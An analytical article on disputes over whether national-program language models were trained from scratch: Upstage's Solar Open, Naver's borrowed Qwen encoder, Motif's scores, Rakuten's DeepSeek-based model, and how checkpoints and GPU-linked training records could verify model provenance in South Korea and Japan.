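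Ko also argued in his first report that layers with the same number were more alike across the two models than they should be, and that this proved direct descent. To test this, Sionic AI compared each of 47 Solar Open layers with each of 47 GLM layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for the rest, and the Pearson correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. If Upstage had copied GLM's layers and shifted them by a few places, a chart of the correlations would have shown a line of high values away from the diagonal, but there was none.

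The gains also differ in size, which is the kind of evidence Lim had asked for. Solar Open's gains average 0.3 to 0.4 in most layers, while GLM's average about 1.0. Fine-tuning changed INTELLECT-3's gains by an average of only about 0.0005 in the first layer and about 0.000001 by layer 40. The gap between Solar Open and GLM is more than a thousand times the larger of those changes.

This is strong evidence against an ordinary fine-tuned copy, but it covers only the gains. A developer could hide a copy by multiplying each gain by a different number and dividing the matching entries in the next weight matrices by that number. This would destroy the correlation without changing the model's outputs. Long retraining might also weaken the correlation. Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm parameters cannot settle whether one model was derived from another, and recommends methods that examine more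 of the model.

Some of the other evidence was public and concerned the models' architectures. Solar Open has 48 layers, while GLM-4.5-Air has 46. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, every layer of Solar Open uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, while GLM-4.5 begins with ordinary dense layers. A team could work around these differences, but it could not load GLM's weights directly into Solar Open's structure and continue training.

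### What Upstage showed on 2 January

Kim first defined "from scratch" as random initialization followed by the company's own training. Under this definition, a developer could still use a published architecture and open inference code (the software that runs a finished model). He then showed the company's Weights & Biases records on screen, including checkpoints, and zoomed in on graphs of the loss and the number of tokens.

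KoreaTechDesk reports that the model's loss started high and gradually fell during training, while its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose. Kim called the record "the equivalent of a parenting diary".

A high initial loss is good evidence that Upstage did not simply load GLM with its tokenizer and continue training. It is weaker evidence against Ko's theory. Dong-A Ilbo reports that he thought Upstage had kept GLM's LayerNorm parameters and retrained the embeddings, attention layers and experts. If the retrained parts had started from random values, the loss would have started near 12.2, as it does for a fully random model.

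The loss would also have started high if Upstage had copied everything inside the model and attached new, random embeddings for its own vocabulary, but it would then probably have fallen unusually fast. The first few thousand steps therefore matter more than the starting point. The most direct test would be to inspect a checkpoint from step 0, in which all the gains should equal exactly 1 if Upstage used the standard initialization. Press accounts of the session mention checkpoints but give no step numbers.

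The rising MMLU scores are also evidence against light fine-tuning. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have scored well from the start, while a model trained from scratch begins at about the level of guessing. A copy with new embeddings might also begin at that level, but its scores should recover quickly.

The token graph is the least informative of the three. Dong-A Ilbo suggests that the loss and token curves would have lost their regular shape if Upstage had used another model. That check might detect another model's weights being swapped in halfway through a run, but it would not detect weights loaded before the first step, because every point on the graph would come afterwards.

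According to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage said that only 0.0004 percent of its parameters matched those of the Chinese model and that the other 99.9996 percent were "statistically unique". The 0.0004 percent is easy to misread, because it seems to be the share of the model that Ko had examined. Two lists of gains in each of 48 layers, plus one at the end of the model, make 97 lists of 4,096, or 397,312 gains. That is 0.000387 percent of the model's 102.6 billion weights, which matches the more precise figure that Dong-A Ilbo quotes from Kim.

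So the number shows how little of the model Ko had tested, but not whether the rest is different. It is also a weak defense against a sound test, because INTELLECT-3's gains are an equally tiny part of that model and are enough to reveal its origin.

The tokenizer evidence was better. One allegation was that Upstage had taken GLM's vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens and added 45,000 of its own to reach 196,000. If so, the two vocabularies would share all 151,000, or 77 percent of Solar Open's. Kim put the overlap at about 80,000, or 41 percent, which anyone can check because both tokenizers are public. An overlap that small rules out a simple extension of GLM's vocabulary, although a different tokenizer does not prove that the weights are original.

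### What outsiders could check

Viewers could only pause the video of the session and read values off the enlarged curves, and they had no checkpoint to test. Asia Business Daily nevertheless wrote that Upstage "disclosed the entire training record" at the session.

Upstage's known public releases are more limited. Upstage's *Solar Open 100B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists the final weights and the code, each under its own license. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* also lists the technical report. Kim promised to open the intermediate checkpoints and the complete Weights & Biases project, but neither seems to be available for public download. No one appears to have published a replay of any part of the run.

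Showing the records on a screen did not prove that they were genuine. Weights & Biases, an outside company, stores the data, but it accepts whatever numbers the developer's software sends, so a team could send it a made-up run from the beginning. ZDNet Korea's comparison of the service to a flight recorder, in which it is hard to leave out entries or alter them later, is therefore partly right.

The timing is a better reason to believe Upstage. Only 26 hours passed between Ko's report and the session, which is very little time to invent a consistent record of three months of training. But a company that had planned to deceive the government could have prepared a false record earlier. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry would verify the model again before the final evaluation.

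### What settled the dispute

Ko's accusation failed mainly because his statistic was flawed. He had moved on to other arguments before Kim showed any curves, and in the apology that Venture Square quotes, he conceded the point about cosine similarity and did not mention the logs.

The accusation had failed, and the better comparison of weights then provided some positive evidence for Upstage. The comparison was possible only because Upstage had released the weights. If the model had been available only through a paid service, neither Ko nor his critics could have compared the gains, and the public would have had to choose between Ko's suspicions and Kim's graphs.

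The logs probably did more for public confidence. On 3 January the science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, wrote that Upstage had presented evidence based on data, and said the debate made him optimistic about Korean AI. A genuine record that begins with random weights also rules out copying from any model, whereas even a perfect test against GLM leaves open the possibility that the weights came from another one. But the audience had to trust that the record was genuine and belonged to the released model. If a sound test had found a correlation near 1 between Upstage's weights and GLM's, showing a loss curve on a screen would not have cleared Upstage.

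In July 2026, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a model with 250 billion parameters that Upstage initialized from Solar Open 100B. Tracing the new model back to random weights therefore requires Solar Open 100B's training record too.

### The borrowed code

Ko had a stronger case about the code. In a later post, quoted by Asia Business Daily, he said Upstage appeared to have used most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code unchanged. He accepted that this was common in AI research, but said it was customary to name the source from the beginning.

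Kim replied that Upstage could not have reused training code because the major developers of open models do not publish theirs. That is a fair answer to Ko's wording, but the evidence was in the inference code. Solar Open's code still contained a special case written for GLM's layers, even though the two models have different numbers of layers. Kim acknowledged that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase so that existing software could run the model. The Apache 2.0 license allows this. After the dispute began, Upstage added a copyright line for Zhipu to its license file, and Kim said the change was meant to cite the source accurately.

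The original attribution also contained an error. A Hugging Face user compared the files and found that Upstage's code comment credited the dense version of GLM-4, while the code was closer to the mixture-of-experts version. Upstage agreed but left the file in place because it was preparing a new version for Transformers, a widely used library of model code, to replace it. In that library, Hugging Face now lists Solar Open's configuration as an extension of GLM-4's, and the model's code imports GLM-4's normalization and expert layers by name. Its attention layer comes from Meta's Llama.

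None of this implies that Upstage copied weights, since a developer can use another model's architecture and still train from scratch. In the technical report, Upstage also lists GLM-4.5 among the designs it studied, and says it kept the number of experts used for each token close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Training logs could not settle whether a national project should allow this much borrowing, because people disagreed about what the government was paying for. Lee Seung-hyun, a vice president at the Korean AI company 42Maru, argued that "from scratch" is a technical term about how a model's weights were produced, and that licenses and AI sovereignty are policy matters. Ko thought that relying closely on Chinese code and designs might defeat the purpose of a project meant to give South Korea its own AI.

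## How did South Korea tie GPU support to proof of how a model was trained?

South Korea's government supplies GPUs to a few companies competing to build Korean foundation models, and it stops supplying those it eliminates from the competition. In January 2026, days after the accusation against Upstage, the government told every company to hand over files that could show how it had trained its model. The files went to an evaluator, and the companies did not have to publish them.

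### The competition

The Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans often shorten to Dokpamo, began in June 2025. That August, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* puts the goal at about 95 percent of the performance of the world's top systems. The government provides GPUs and data, tests the models every six or seven months and removes teams until two are left.

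The GPU support has grown during the project. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives about 768 Nvidia B200s for the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 for the second half. The cost suggests that these figures are per team rather than totals for the whole project. A ministry official told Ahn (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*) that six months' rent comes to about 40 billion won per team, or roughly $30 million. That is about $7 per GPU-hour if each team gets 1,000 GPUs, but it would be about $20, which is far too much, if three teams shared 1,000.

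With 1,000 B200 GPUs instead of 480, Upstage could have finished the main stage of Solar Open's pretraining in about a month, if training speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs.

### What the ministry asked for

On 4 January, ZDNet Korea reported that all five teams would have to submit their final model files and several intermediate checkpoints. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, would examine them. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said a panel of experts would also use the files to check whether each team had built the model described in its plan.

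The submission was confidential. Upstage had done almost the reverse two days earlier, showing its curves publicly but releasing no checkpoints. Bae's list ended with "and so on", so the ministry may have asked for more, but he did not name loss logs, training data or code. Without the data and code, TTA could compare checkpoints with each other and with public models, but it could not replay the training between them.

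According to ZDNet Korea, intermediate checkpoints can reveal whether the model started from random weights, whether its training followed a continuous path, and whether outside weights were added partway through.

The first requires a checkpoint from very early in training, ideally step 0, where a verifier with the code and seed can regenerate the same random weights.

Continuity depends on the spacing. With typical settings, Adam changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so over n steps

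change in a weight ≤ n × learning rate (approximately)

At a learning rate of 0.0003, the limit is about 0.01 over 36 steps and 0.3 over 1,000 steps. Developers often start weights at random values of around 0.02, so the second limit is loose enough to let someone replace the whole model between two checkpoints. A verifier with widely spaced checkpoints therefore has to check whether the changes look like normal training. In normal training, many of the updates cancel out, so after the early phase each part of the model still closely resembles itself 1,000 steps later. If one part suddenly stops resembling its earlier version, the developer needs to explain why.

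Weights taken from another model are easiest to find when the developer never trained them further, because they stay identical in every checkpoint and match the public model they came from. If the developer did train them further, the verifier has to look for a close match, as Sionic AI did when it compared GLM-4.5-Air with a known derivative.

The demand was weaker than it could have been because it came after the teams had presented their models on 30 December. The ministry wanted a result by about 15 January. The teams could submit only checkpoints they had happened to keep, and no earlier commitment prevented a dishonest team from preparing suitable ones afterwards. The ministry does not seem to have published TTA's findings.

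### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

The ministry announced the first result on 15 January. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert assessment and 25 for the views of users. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points and the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry did not publish the other scores, saying it wanted to avoid harming the companies.

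The ministry removed two teams, although it had planned to remove only one. NC AI was removed for its score after missing a threshold in the benchmark tests, Digital Today reports. Naver Cloud scored high enough to stay, and the Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) confirms that NC AI would have been the only team removed on points alone. The ministry removed Naver Cloud because its model contained weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba.

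The borrowed weights were in an encoder, the part of the model that turns images or sound into numbers that the language model can use. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) that Naver had used outside weights for both its video and its audio encoder and had kept them frozen. But Digital Today reported that Naver fine-tuned some of the weights of a Qwen vision encoder. Comparing two checkpoints would be enough to decide between these accounts, because frozen weights do not change during training.

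Ryu did not cite any checkpoints, however. He said that Naver had disclosed in its own technical report that it used the weights, and he also cited the technical reports when he explained why the other four teams had met the requirement. TTA's examination may have confirmed all this, but the public case against Naver was based on Naver's own disclosure. If the ministry relied only on such reports, teams would have a reason to leave out awkward details, and the checkpoint examination is useful mainly against teams that do.

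Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the project. The ministry disregarded this explanation because it came too late. The Asia Business Daily says the evaluation was under way by then, while in Inven Global's transcript Ryu says it was over. The defense was not very strong in any case. An encoder can hold a small share of a model's weights and still be the only part that turns pictures into something the model can process, and Naver could have used its own encoder if it was suitable.

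The ministry judged independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. On the technical side, a team could use open-source material but had to reset the weights and train them itself on data it had obtained independently. On the policy side, the government wanted the project to reduce the country's dependence on foreign models and give Korean companies the experience of building their own. Ryu objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience", so it did not help Naver that Qwen's license allowed the use.

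On the ethical side, evaluators criticized both Upstage and SK Telecom for how they had cited other people's work. Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director general for AI policy, told The Asia Business Daily that the evaluators factored such criticism into their scores. It did not disqualify either company.

A training record is most useful for the technical test. It also gives some evidence for the policy test, since a team that trained a model from random weights must have gained the experience. It is of little use for checking whether the team credited others' work, which evaluators can do by comparing the team's code and papers with the work they draw on.

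### Was the rule clear beforehand?

When the ministry invited applications in 2025, it ruled out models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. Digital Today also reports that the project's guidance defined the model it sought as a domestic one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training. The complaint about Naver's model concerned its encoders, so Naver was not accused of submitting a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, but it had not done everything itself either.

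ZDNet Korea blames the dispute on the lack of a detailed definition of "from scratch". The term technically means random initialization, but people in the policy debate stretched it to cover borrowed architectures and modules. Serious discussion of the criteria began only after the government had named the five teams, who by then were trying to reach world-class performance quickly with limited resources. Most of them relied on open-source work to some extent.

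Other critics thought that the starting weights were the wrong thing to test. Lim Jung-hwan, chief executive of the start-up Motif Technologies, described in ZDNet Korea a hypothetical team that copied the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 exactly and retrained it from the beginning. The team would have trained from scratch, he said, but nobody would call the result an independent Korean model. He cared more about what a developer had tried to improve in the design. The record of such a run would be flawless, with random weights at the start, a continuous path and nothing from outside, so TTA could approve every checkpoint without learning whether the team had contributed an idea of its own.

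Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the legal right and the practical ability to modify and operate a model. Naver's encoder would probably pass this test, as nobody disputed its license. Lee Seung-hyun, the vice president at 42Maru who defended the technical meaning of "from scratch" in the Upstage dispute, proposed a scale of sovereignty grades. A team could reach a high grade with a foreign architecture if it trained all the weights itself and so controlled them, which Upstage did but Naver did not. An evaluator would mostly need the license to apply Lee Kyung-jeon's test and the design documents to apply Lim's. Only Lee Seung-hyun's scale depends heavily on the training record.

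The ministry answered that it did not object to open source. Ryu pointed out that everyone uses the transformer, the published architecture behind nearly all language models, but he objected to taking another company's finished work and using it unchanged. He said the guide for applicants and the information sessions had explained the requirements, and Naver had never asked about its encoders. The ministry also maintained that researchers and companies in Korea and abroad widely accept initializing the weights as a basic condition.

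I think the ministry was right about Naver, because "everything from design to pre-training" is hard to reconcile with using someone else's trained encoder. Its rules were less clear on borderline cases. ZDNet Korea noted in January that no official document specified how similar two architectures could be or whether a team could reuse a tokenizer. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, found the decision on Naver predictable, but he too thought the government might have to make its criteria as specific as possible.

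Ryu promised more detail for the second stage, including scores that varied with how much of the training a team had done itself. This would be fairer than a single pass or fail, but it would demand more of the record. An evaluator would need to know the history of each component, including the encoders, and not only of the language model. In June the ministry was still working on the guidelines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*

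### The August evaluation and Motif's removal

The ministry opened a new call to replace the second team it had lost, and promised the newcomer the same GPUs and total time. Naver and NC AI were free to apply again but declined. Lim's company, Motif, got the place and had until the end of July to finish its model, a month after the other teams' deadline.

On 18 August the ministry removed Motif. Its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, while Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31. The ministry said Motif had done worse on usability and practical application.

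Motif filed an objection. According to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, it did not ask for its place back. It wanted the detailed scores, the reasons behind the expert assessment, and to know whether users had tested the models without seeing who made them. On 27 August the ministry published the scores, with the consent of the other teams. Choi, Ahn and Seo (최, 안 and 서, 2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, list them:

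| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four. That happened only because the index is scored out of 100 but counted for 25 points. Motif's question about the users had more merit. Without the user scores, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have come last with 50.1.

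The users knew which company had made each model. Kim (김, 2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reports that 49 professional AI users and 185 members of the public took part, and that nobody has established how much a company's name affected the scores. Ryu had said at the August briefing that the public's 10 points did not change the outcome. The ministry said it would review Motif's objection mainly for procedural faults. In November, the competition still included only the other three teams.

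The published scores do not show how much independence counted. The ministry told Lee that it had put more emphasis on independence after the first stage, but any points for this are part of the expert assessment, where only 2.4 points separated the best team from the worst.

The second stage also raised the question of whether teams had trained their models to score well on particular benchmarks. People in the industry claimed that AfterQuery, an American data company, had offered the teams data and methods for doing so. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. But someone in the industry told Seo (서, 2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which are a poor guide to the data and methods behind it. A complete record of the training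 data would be a more direct way to find out. Checkpoints alone would not be, because they contain the results of training and not the text used for it.

### Solar Open 2 and the problem of earlier generations

Upstage's August entry was Solar Open 2, which it had initialized from Solar Open 100B. Starting from scratch would have discarded the extensive knowledge the older model had gained in training.

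This complicates the ministry's first question, which is whether the model started from random weights. For the second run alone, the answer is no. An evaluator would see a low starting loss and an already trained first checkpoint, and would see the same if Upstage had copied another developer's model. The difference is where the starting weights came from, which the record of the second run cannot establish by itself.

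The evaluator therefore has to trace the model back in three stages. The first is the run that produced Solar Open 2, from its final weights to its starting weights. The second is the conversion from Solar Open 100B. Solar Open 2 has over 147 billion more weights, so even if Upstage kept all the old ones, it had to create the rest, perhaps by copying existing weights or drawing new ones at random. If Upstage supplies the conversion program, any random seed and the exact checkpoint it started from, the evaluator can run the program and compare the result with the first checkpoint of the new run. This takes far less compute than replaying training. The third stage is Solar Open 100B's own training record, back to its random initialization.

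A gap at any of these points would let a team use outside weights undetected. Suppose a team secretly built its first model on a foreign one, then trained a larger model from that first model and kept honest records the second time. The larger model's record would be entirely true, but the model would still descend from the foreign weights. The evaluator could discover this only by checking how the first model was trained.

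The first model's checkpoints therefore matter for as long as anyone builds on it. TTA should have received some of Solar Open 100B's checkpoints in January 2026. If it kept them, it can check whether the starting weights of Solar Open 2 descend from the model it examined then. If it did not, it has to ask Upstage for them again, and it cannot confirm that they are the same files unless somebody recorded their cryptographic fingerprints.

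Other teams also reuse their own weights. LG AI Research made K-EXAONE 2.5 by training K-EXAONE 2.0 further. Lee (이, 2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that LG claims a gain of more than 70 percent across 24 measures in eight weeks. Evaluations are only about half a year apart, so requiring every team to restart from random weights each time would waste much of the GPU time the government pays for. It would also do little for the project's aims, since a team that builds on its own earlier model is still using its own training experience. The rule makes more sense if it requires a random start only once, at the beginning of a line of models.

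### The third stage and the redesign

The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to finish their next models, and the ministry plans to choose two of them by about mid-February. In early November, the ministry had not settled the rules. Kim reports that it was discussing with the teams whether to hide company and model names from the users. Officials doubted this would work, because users may be able to identify a model by questioning it. The ministry also intends to adjust the targets as AI changes, which Seo (서, 2026) calls a "moving target" in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. These proposals concern how to measure the models' quality and would not give evaluators any new evidence about their training.

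Under the original plan, each of the two finalists would get 1,000 GPUs. *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (Cho [조], 2026) reports that the ministry now expects to change the amount and form of this support because it wants to concentrate resources on a separate program for models that can compete with the world's best. It has proposed 4.7 trillion won for that program in 2027, including 3.9 trillion won to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs.

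Ryu said that events had been very difficult to predict and that models had improved much faster since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April. He also pointed out that the application guidelines allowed the government to adjust or suspend its support depending on the budget. A team that failed to show how it had trained its model could lose its GPUs, and even a team that passed might not get the amount it had originally been competing for.

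The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes Bae as saying that the existing program is meant to spread Korean AI through industry and the public sector, while the new one is for problems that current models cannot solve and for defense against cyberattacks. Choi Kyoung-jin, a professor at Gachon University, suggested that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for datasets. If the government builds on existing models, the question of where their weights came from will also apply to the new program.

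The two finalists will get the first offers to join the new program. In September, Seoul Shinmun reported that the leading option was a jointly owned company in which several firms would build one model. The model's training record could then begin in one firm's files and continue in another's.

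## Why would a government use GPU access to obtain training records?

A government that supplies GPUs can ask for a training record in return, and a company that needs the GPUs has a strong reason to agree. The right record depends on what the government wants to find out, such as whether a company built the model it promised, whether that model relies on foreign weights or licenses, or whether somebody has carried out a dangerous training run. South Korea worried mostly about foreign weights. Japan also pays for its companies' GPUs but asks for much less evidence, and in March 2026 one of those companies released a model that very probably came from China's DeepSeek.

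### Accounting, independence and safety

To account for public money, an auditor needs the plan that the government approved, the number of GPU-hours used, and a dated log that ends at the delivered weights. The auditor can then check whether the amounts fit together. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for every token:

training computation ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

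Solar Open has 12 billion active weights, and Upstage trained it on 19.7 trillion tokens, so its main run took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). Over 480 GPUs and 66 days, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per GPU per day. If a company billed the government for three times as many GPU-days for the same run, the auditor would ask what the extra GPU-days were used for. They may well have gone to legitimate work such as experiments and failed runs, which took up most of the GPU time for Olmo 3.

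GPU-hours are weak evidence of whether a model was developed independently, because independence depends on where its components came from. To judge that, an evaluator needs early checkpoints and the history of every component, as in South Korea. Licenses are easier to check. Once the record names the outside components, a lawyer can read their licenses and doesn't need the loss curves.

Safety oversight asks the most of a record, because the government wants to establish that something did not happen. A flawless record of one run is no evidence about another run that the developer kept quiet about. The verifier therefore has to account for all the developer's chips:

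unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − what the declared runs used

A Korean team with 1,000 B200s for six months could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Solar Open's speed. If it declared a single run of Solar Open's size, it would still have enough compute for four more. A safety record therefore has to include failed experiments as well as the declared run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme in which a developer shows that it did not carry out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs it did carry out. Shavit suggests that, besides the size of a run, a verifier could check whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, and how well the model scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

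### Why GPUs make a good condition

Governments could in principle attach conditions to data or research grants, but GPUs have practical advantages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists four: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies supply them. It is also much easier to keep someone from using a chip than from using a published idea.

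A government can learn little about how chips are used from the chips alone. Shavit points out that a beneficial model and a criminal one may need the same hardware and differ only in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so countries have relied on inspectors since 1970 to confirm what each plant produces. A training record would similarly help confirm what a data center trains.

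GPU support also lets a government request training records more than once, as South Korea can at every evaluation. A program that pays for a single run loses this leverage once the company has used the GPU time, unless it can demand money back, as Japan's can. NEDO warns applicants in its *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) that it may cancel a grant retroactively to its first day and reclaim the subsidy with a surcharge if false information in their documents would harm the project.

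### What Japan's GENIAC asks for

GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, has helped Japanese developers pay for computing since February 2024. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs it with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. Companies rent the GPUs themselves, and the program refunds part of the bill.

METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* gives the draft terms for the 2025 round. The program would cover half the cost for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones and universities, normally for six months. Applicants could train a model from scratch, continue the pretraining of an existing model from any country, or fine-tune a Japanese model, but not a foreign one.

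In return, recipients had to submit regular test results and publish the final ones. If officials asked, they also had to give information about any outside models they had used to generate data or as a starting point, and officials could give instructions about those models. The draft does not require a training log or checkpoints. METI could probably have requested them, because recipients also had to cooperate with questions about their models, but a company that had not saved its checkpoints could not have provided them.

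The draft also defines a Japanese model oddly, as any foundation model whose developer is registered in Japan and has a development site there, wherever the weights came from. Read literally, this would let one company continue pretraining a Chinese model and a second company fine-tune the result as a Japanese one. Closing that gap would require the first company's training record.

In its January 2026 call, NEDO asks recipients to share what they learned, as far as they can, through blog posts or talks, but does not require them to publish data, code or models. A company that trains from scratch and tests its model with users can apply for a year of support instead of six months, so the application form asks whether the project is from scratch. Because the answer can affect whether a company gets six extra months of subsidized GPUs, it would be sensible to check it later against a checkpoint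 from step 0.

### Rakuten's model and DeepSeek

METI chose the e-commerce company Rakuten for GENIAC in July 2025, and Rakuten (2025) planned to start work that August. On 17 March 2026 it released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten (2026) said GENIAC had paid part of the training cost, and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming a model.

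Developers soon found the label "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file of Rakuten's model, according to Coinlive, a news aggregator. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the model has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model), the same as DeepSeek V3. The model's Hugging Face page (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion parameters in total, with 37 billion active per token, but does not mention DeepSeek.

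KOCPC calls the model a repackaged DeepSeek V3. As in Upstage's case, the configuration file alone cannot establish that, because it describes the architecture and not the weights. But Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reports that Rakuten developed its model from one in the open-source community. Together, the configuration file and this report make it very likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Both models are public, so anyone could test this with the kind of comparison that Sionic AI made for Solar Open.

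How much training Rakuten added is harder to find out. It matters because GENIAC's draft terms would have allowed Rakuten to continue pretraining DeepSeek V3, but not just to fine-tune it. Rakuten says that it unveiled the model in December 2025 and fine-tuned it afterwards, so it could have done further pretraining before December. With a log of token counts and a description of the data for each stage, a reviewer could probably find out in an afternoon.

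METI can use the GPU bills it subsidized to work out part of how a model was trained. At Solar Open's efficiency, 480 B200s would need about a day to train a model with 37 billion active weights on another 100 billion tokens. The same GPUs would need more than six months to train it from scratch on as much text as Solar Open was trained on. But METI could not use the bill to tell a short round of continued pretraining from heavy fine-tuning, because the two can use similar amounts of GPU time.

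It is also unclear whether Rakuten built the promised model. According to RCR Wireless' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*, Rakuten planned a lightweight Japanese model with improved memory. Rakuten's model has 671 billion parameters, so it takes a lot of storage even though it uses only 37 billion at a time, and its Hugging Face page does not mention a memory feature. Rakuten may have changed the plan with METI's agreement or may be building the lighter model separately. An auditor would need the approved plan to judge this, and a training log would not help much.

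The public argument was mostly about credit. KOCPC reports that Rakuten dropped DeepSeek's MIT license and added a notice file, which led to accusations of "license laundering". Rakuten had been more open about an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, whose page hosted by NVIDIA lists the French model Mistral-7B as its starting point. METI does not seem to have said publicly whether Rakuten AI 3.0 met its terms.

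Rakuten was not alone in building on a Chinese model. HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*, a summary of a Japanese press report, says that four of the ten GENIAC companies that built on existing models had chosen Chinese ones.

### Japan's larger national model

METI is responding to this dependence by funding a new Japanese model. The ministry had been working on the plan since autumn 2025, so the Rakuten dispute did not prompt it. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, reports support of up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with 387.3 billion yen in the first year and later payments tied to progress.

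One reason given in NEDO's March 2026 plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, is that foreign companies' business strategies may decide how energy-efficient Japan's AI can be if Japanese developers keep building on foreign models. Another is to have a model that Japanese manufacturers can use without exposing their data. The plan also describes it as doubtful that any private company in Japan could pay for enough GPUs alone.

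Outside experts will review the project every year and help decide whether it continues. They will judge the model's performance, with some allowance for developments elsewhere. The plan does not mention a training record, which is surprising for a project about independence, because a model built on foreign weights could also score well. The yearly review would be a convenient time to ask for checkpoints.

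| Program | Foreign weights | What recipients owe | Training record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's foundation-model project | Not allowed | Models for evaluation every six or seven months | Several checkpoints, in confidence |
| GENIAC, 2025 draft | Allowed as a start for further pretraining | Test results; answers about outside models | None listed |
| Japan's national model, 2026 plan | Not specified, but the aim is a domestic model | A yearly performance review; weights for Japanese developers | None mentioned |

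The IndiaAI Mission, Europe's AI factories, and the American and British research-computing programs also give out public computing time. An official in one of these programs who wanted training records would face the same choice between accounting, independence and safety. The official would probably want different files from a university laboratory than from a company building a national model.

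Even a complete training record would not make the Japanese model fully independent. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Noetra, its developer, plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarizes an argument by Stanford researchers that sovereign AI offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give countries control over where AI runs but not over the underlying technology. A government that uses GPU access as leverage over its own companies may therefore be subject to the same leverage from the US government.

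### Reporting, customer checks and chip exports

Safety proposals apply the same leverage to developers that receive no public money. The United States used to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

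The general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was far above the compute used to train most publicly supported models. Solar Open's main run used about one-seventieth of that amount. Even 1,000 B200s running for six months would have reached about a twelfth of it. Noetra's 27,500 GPUs, however, would pass the threshold in less than three months even if they were no faster than the B200s that Upstage used.

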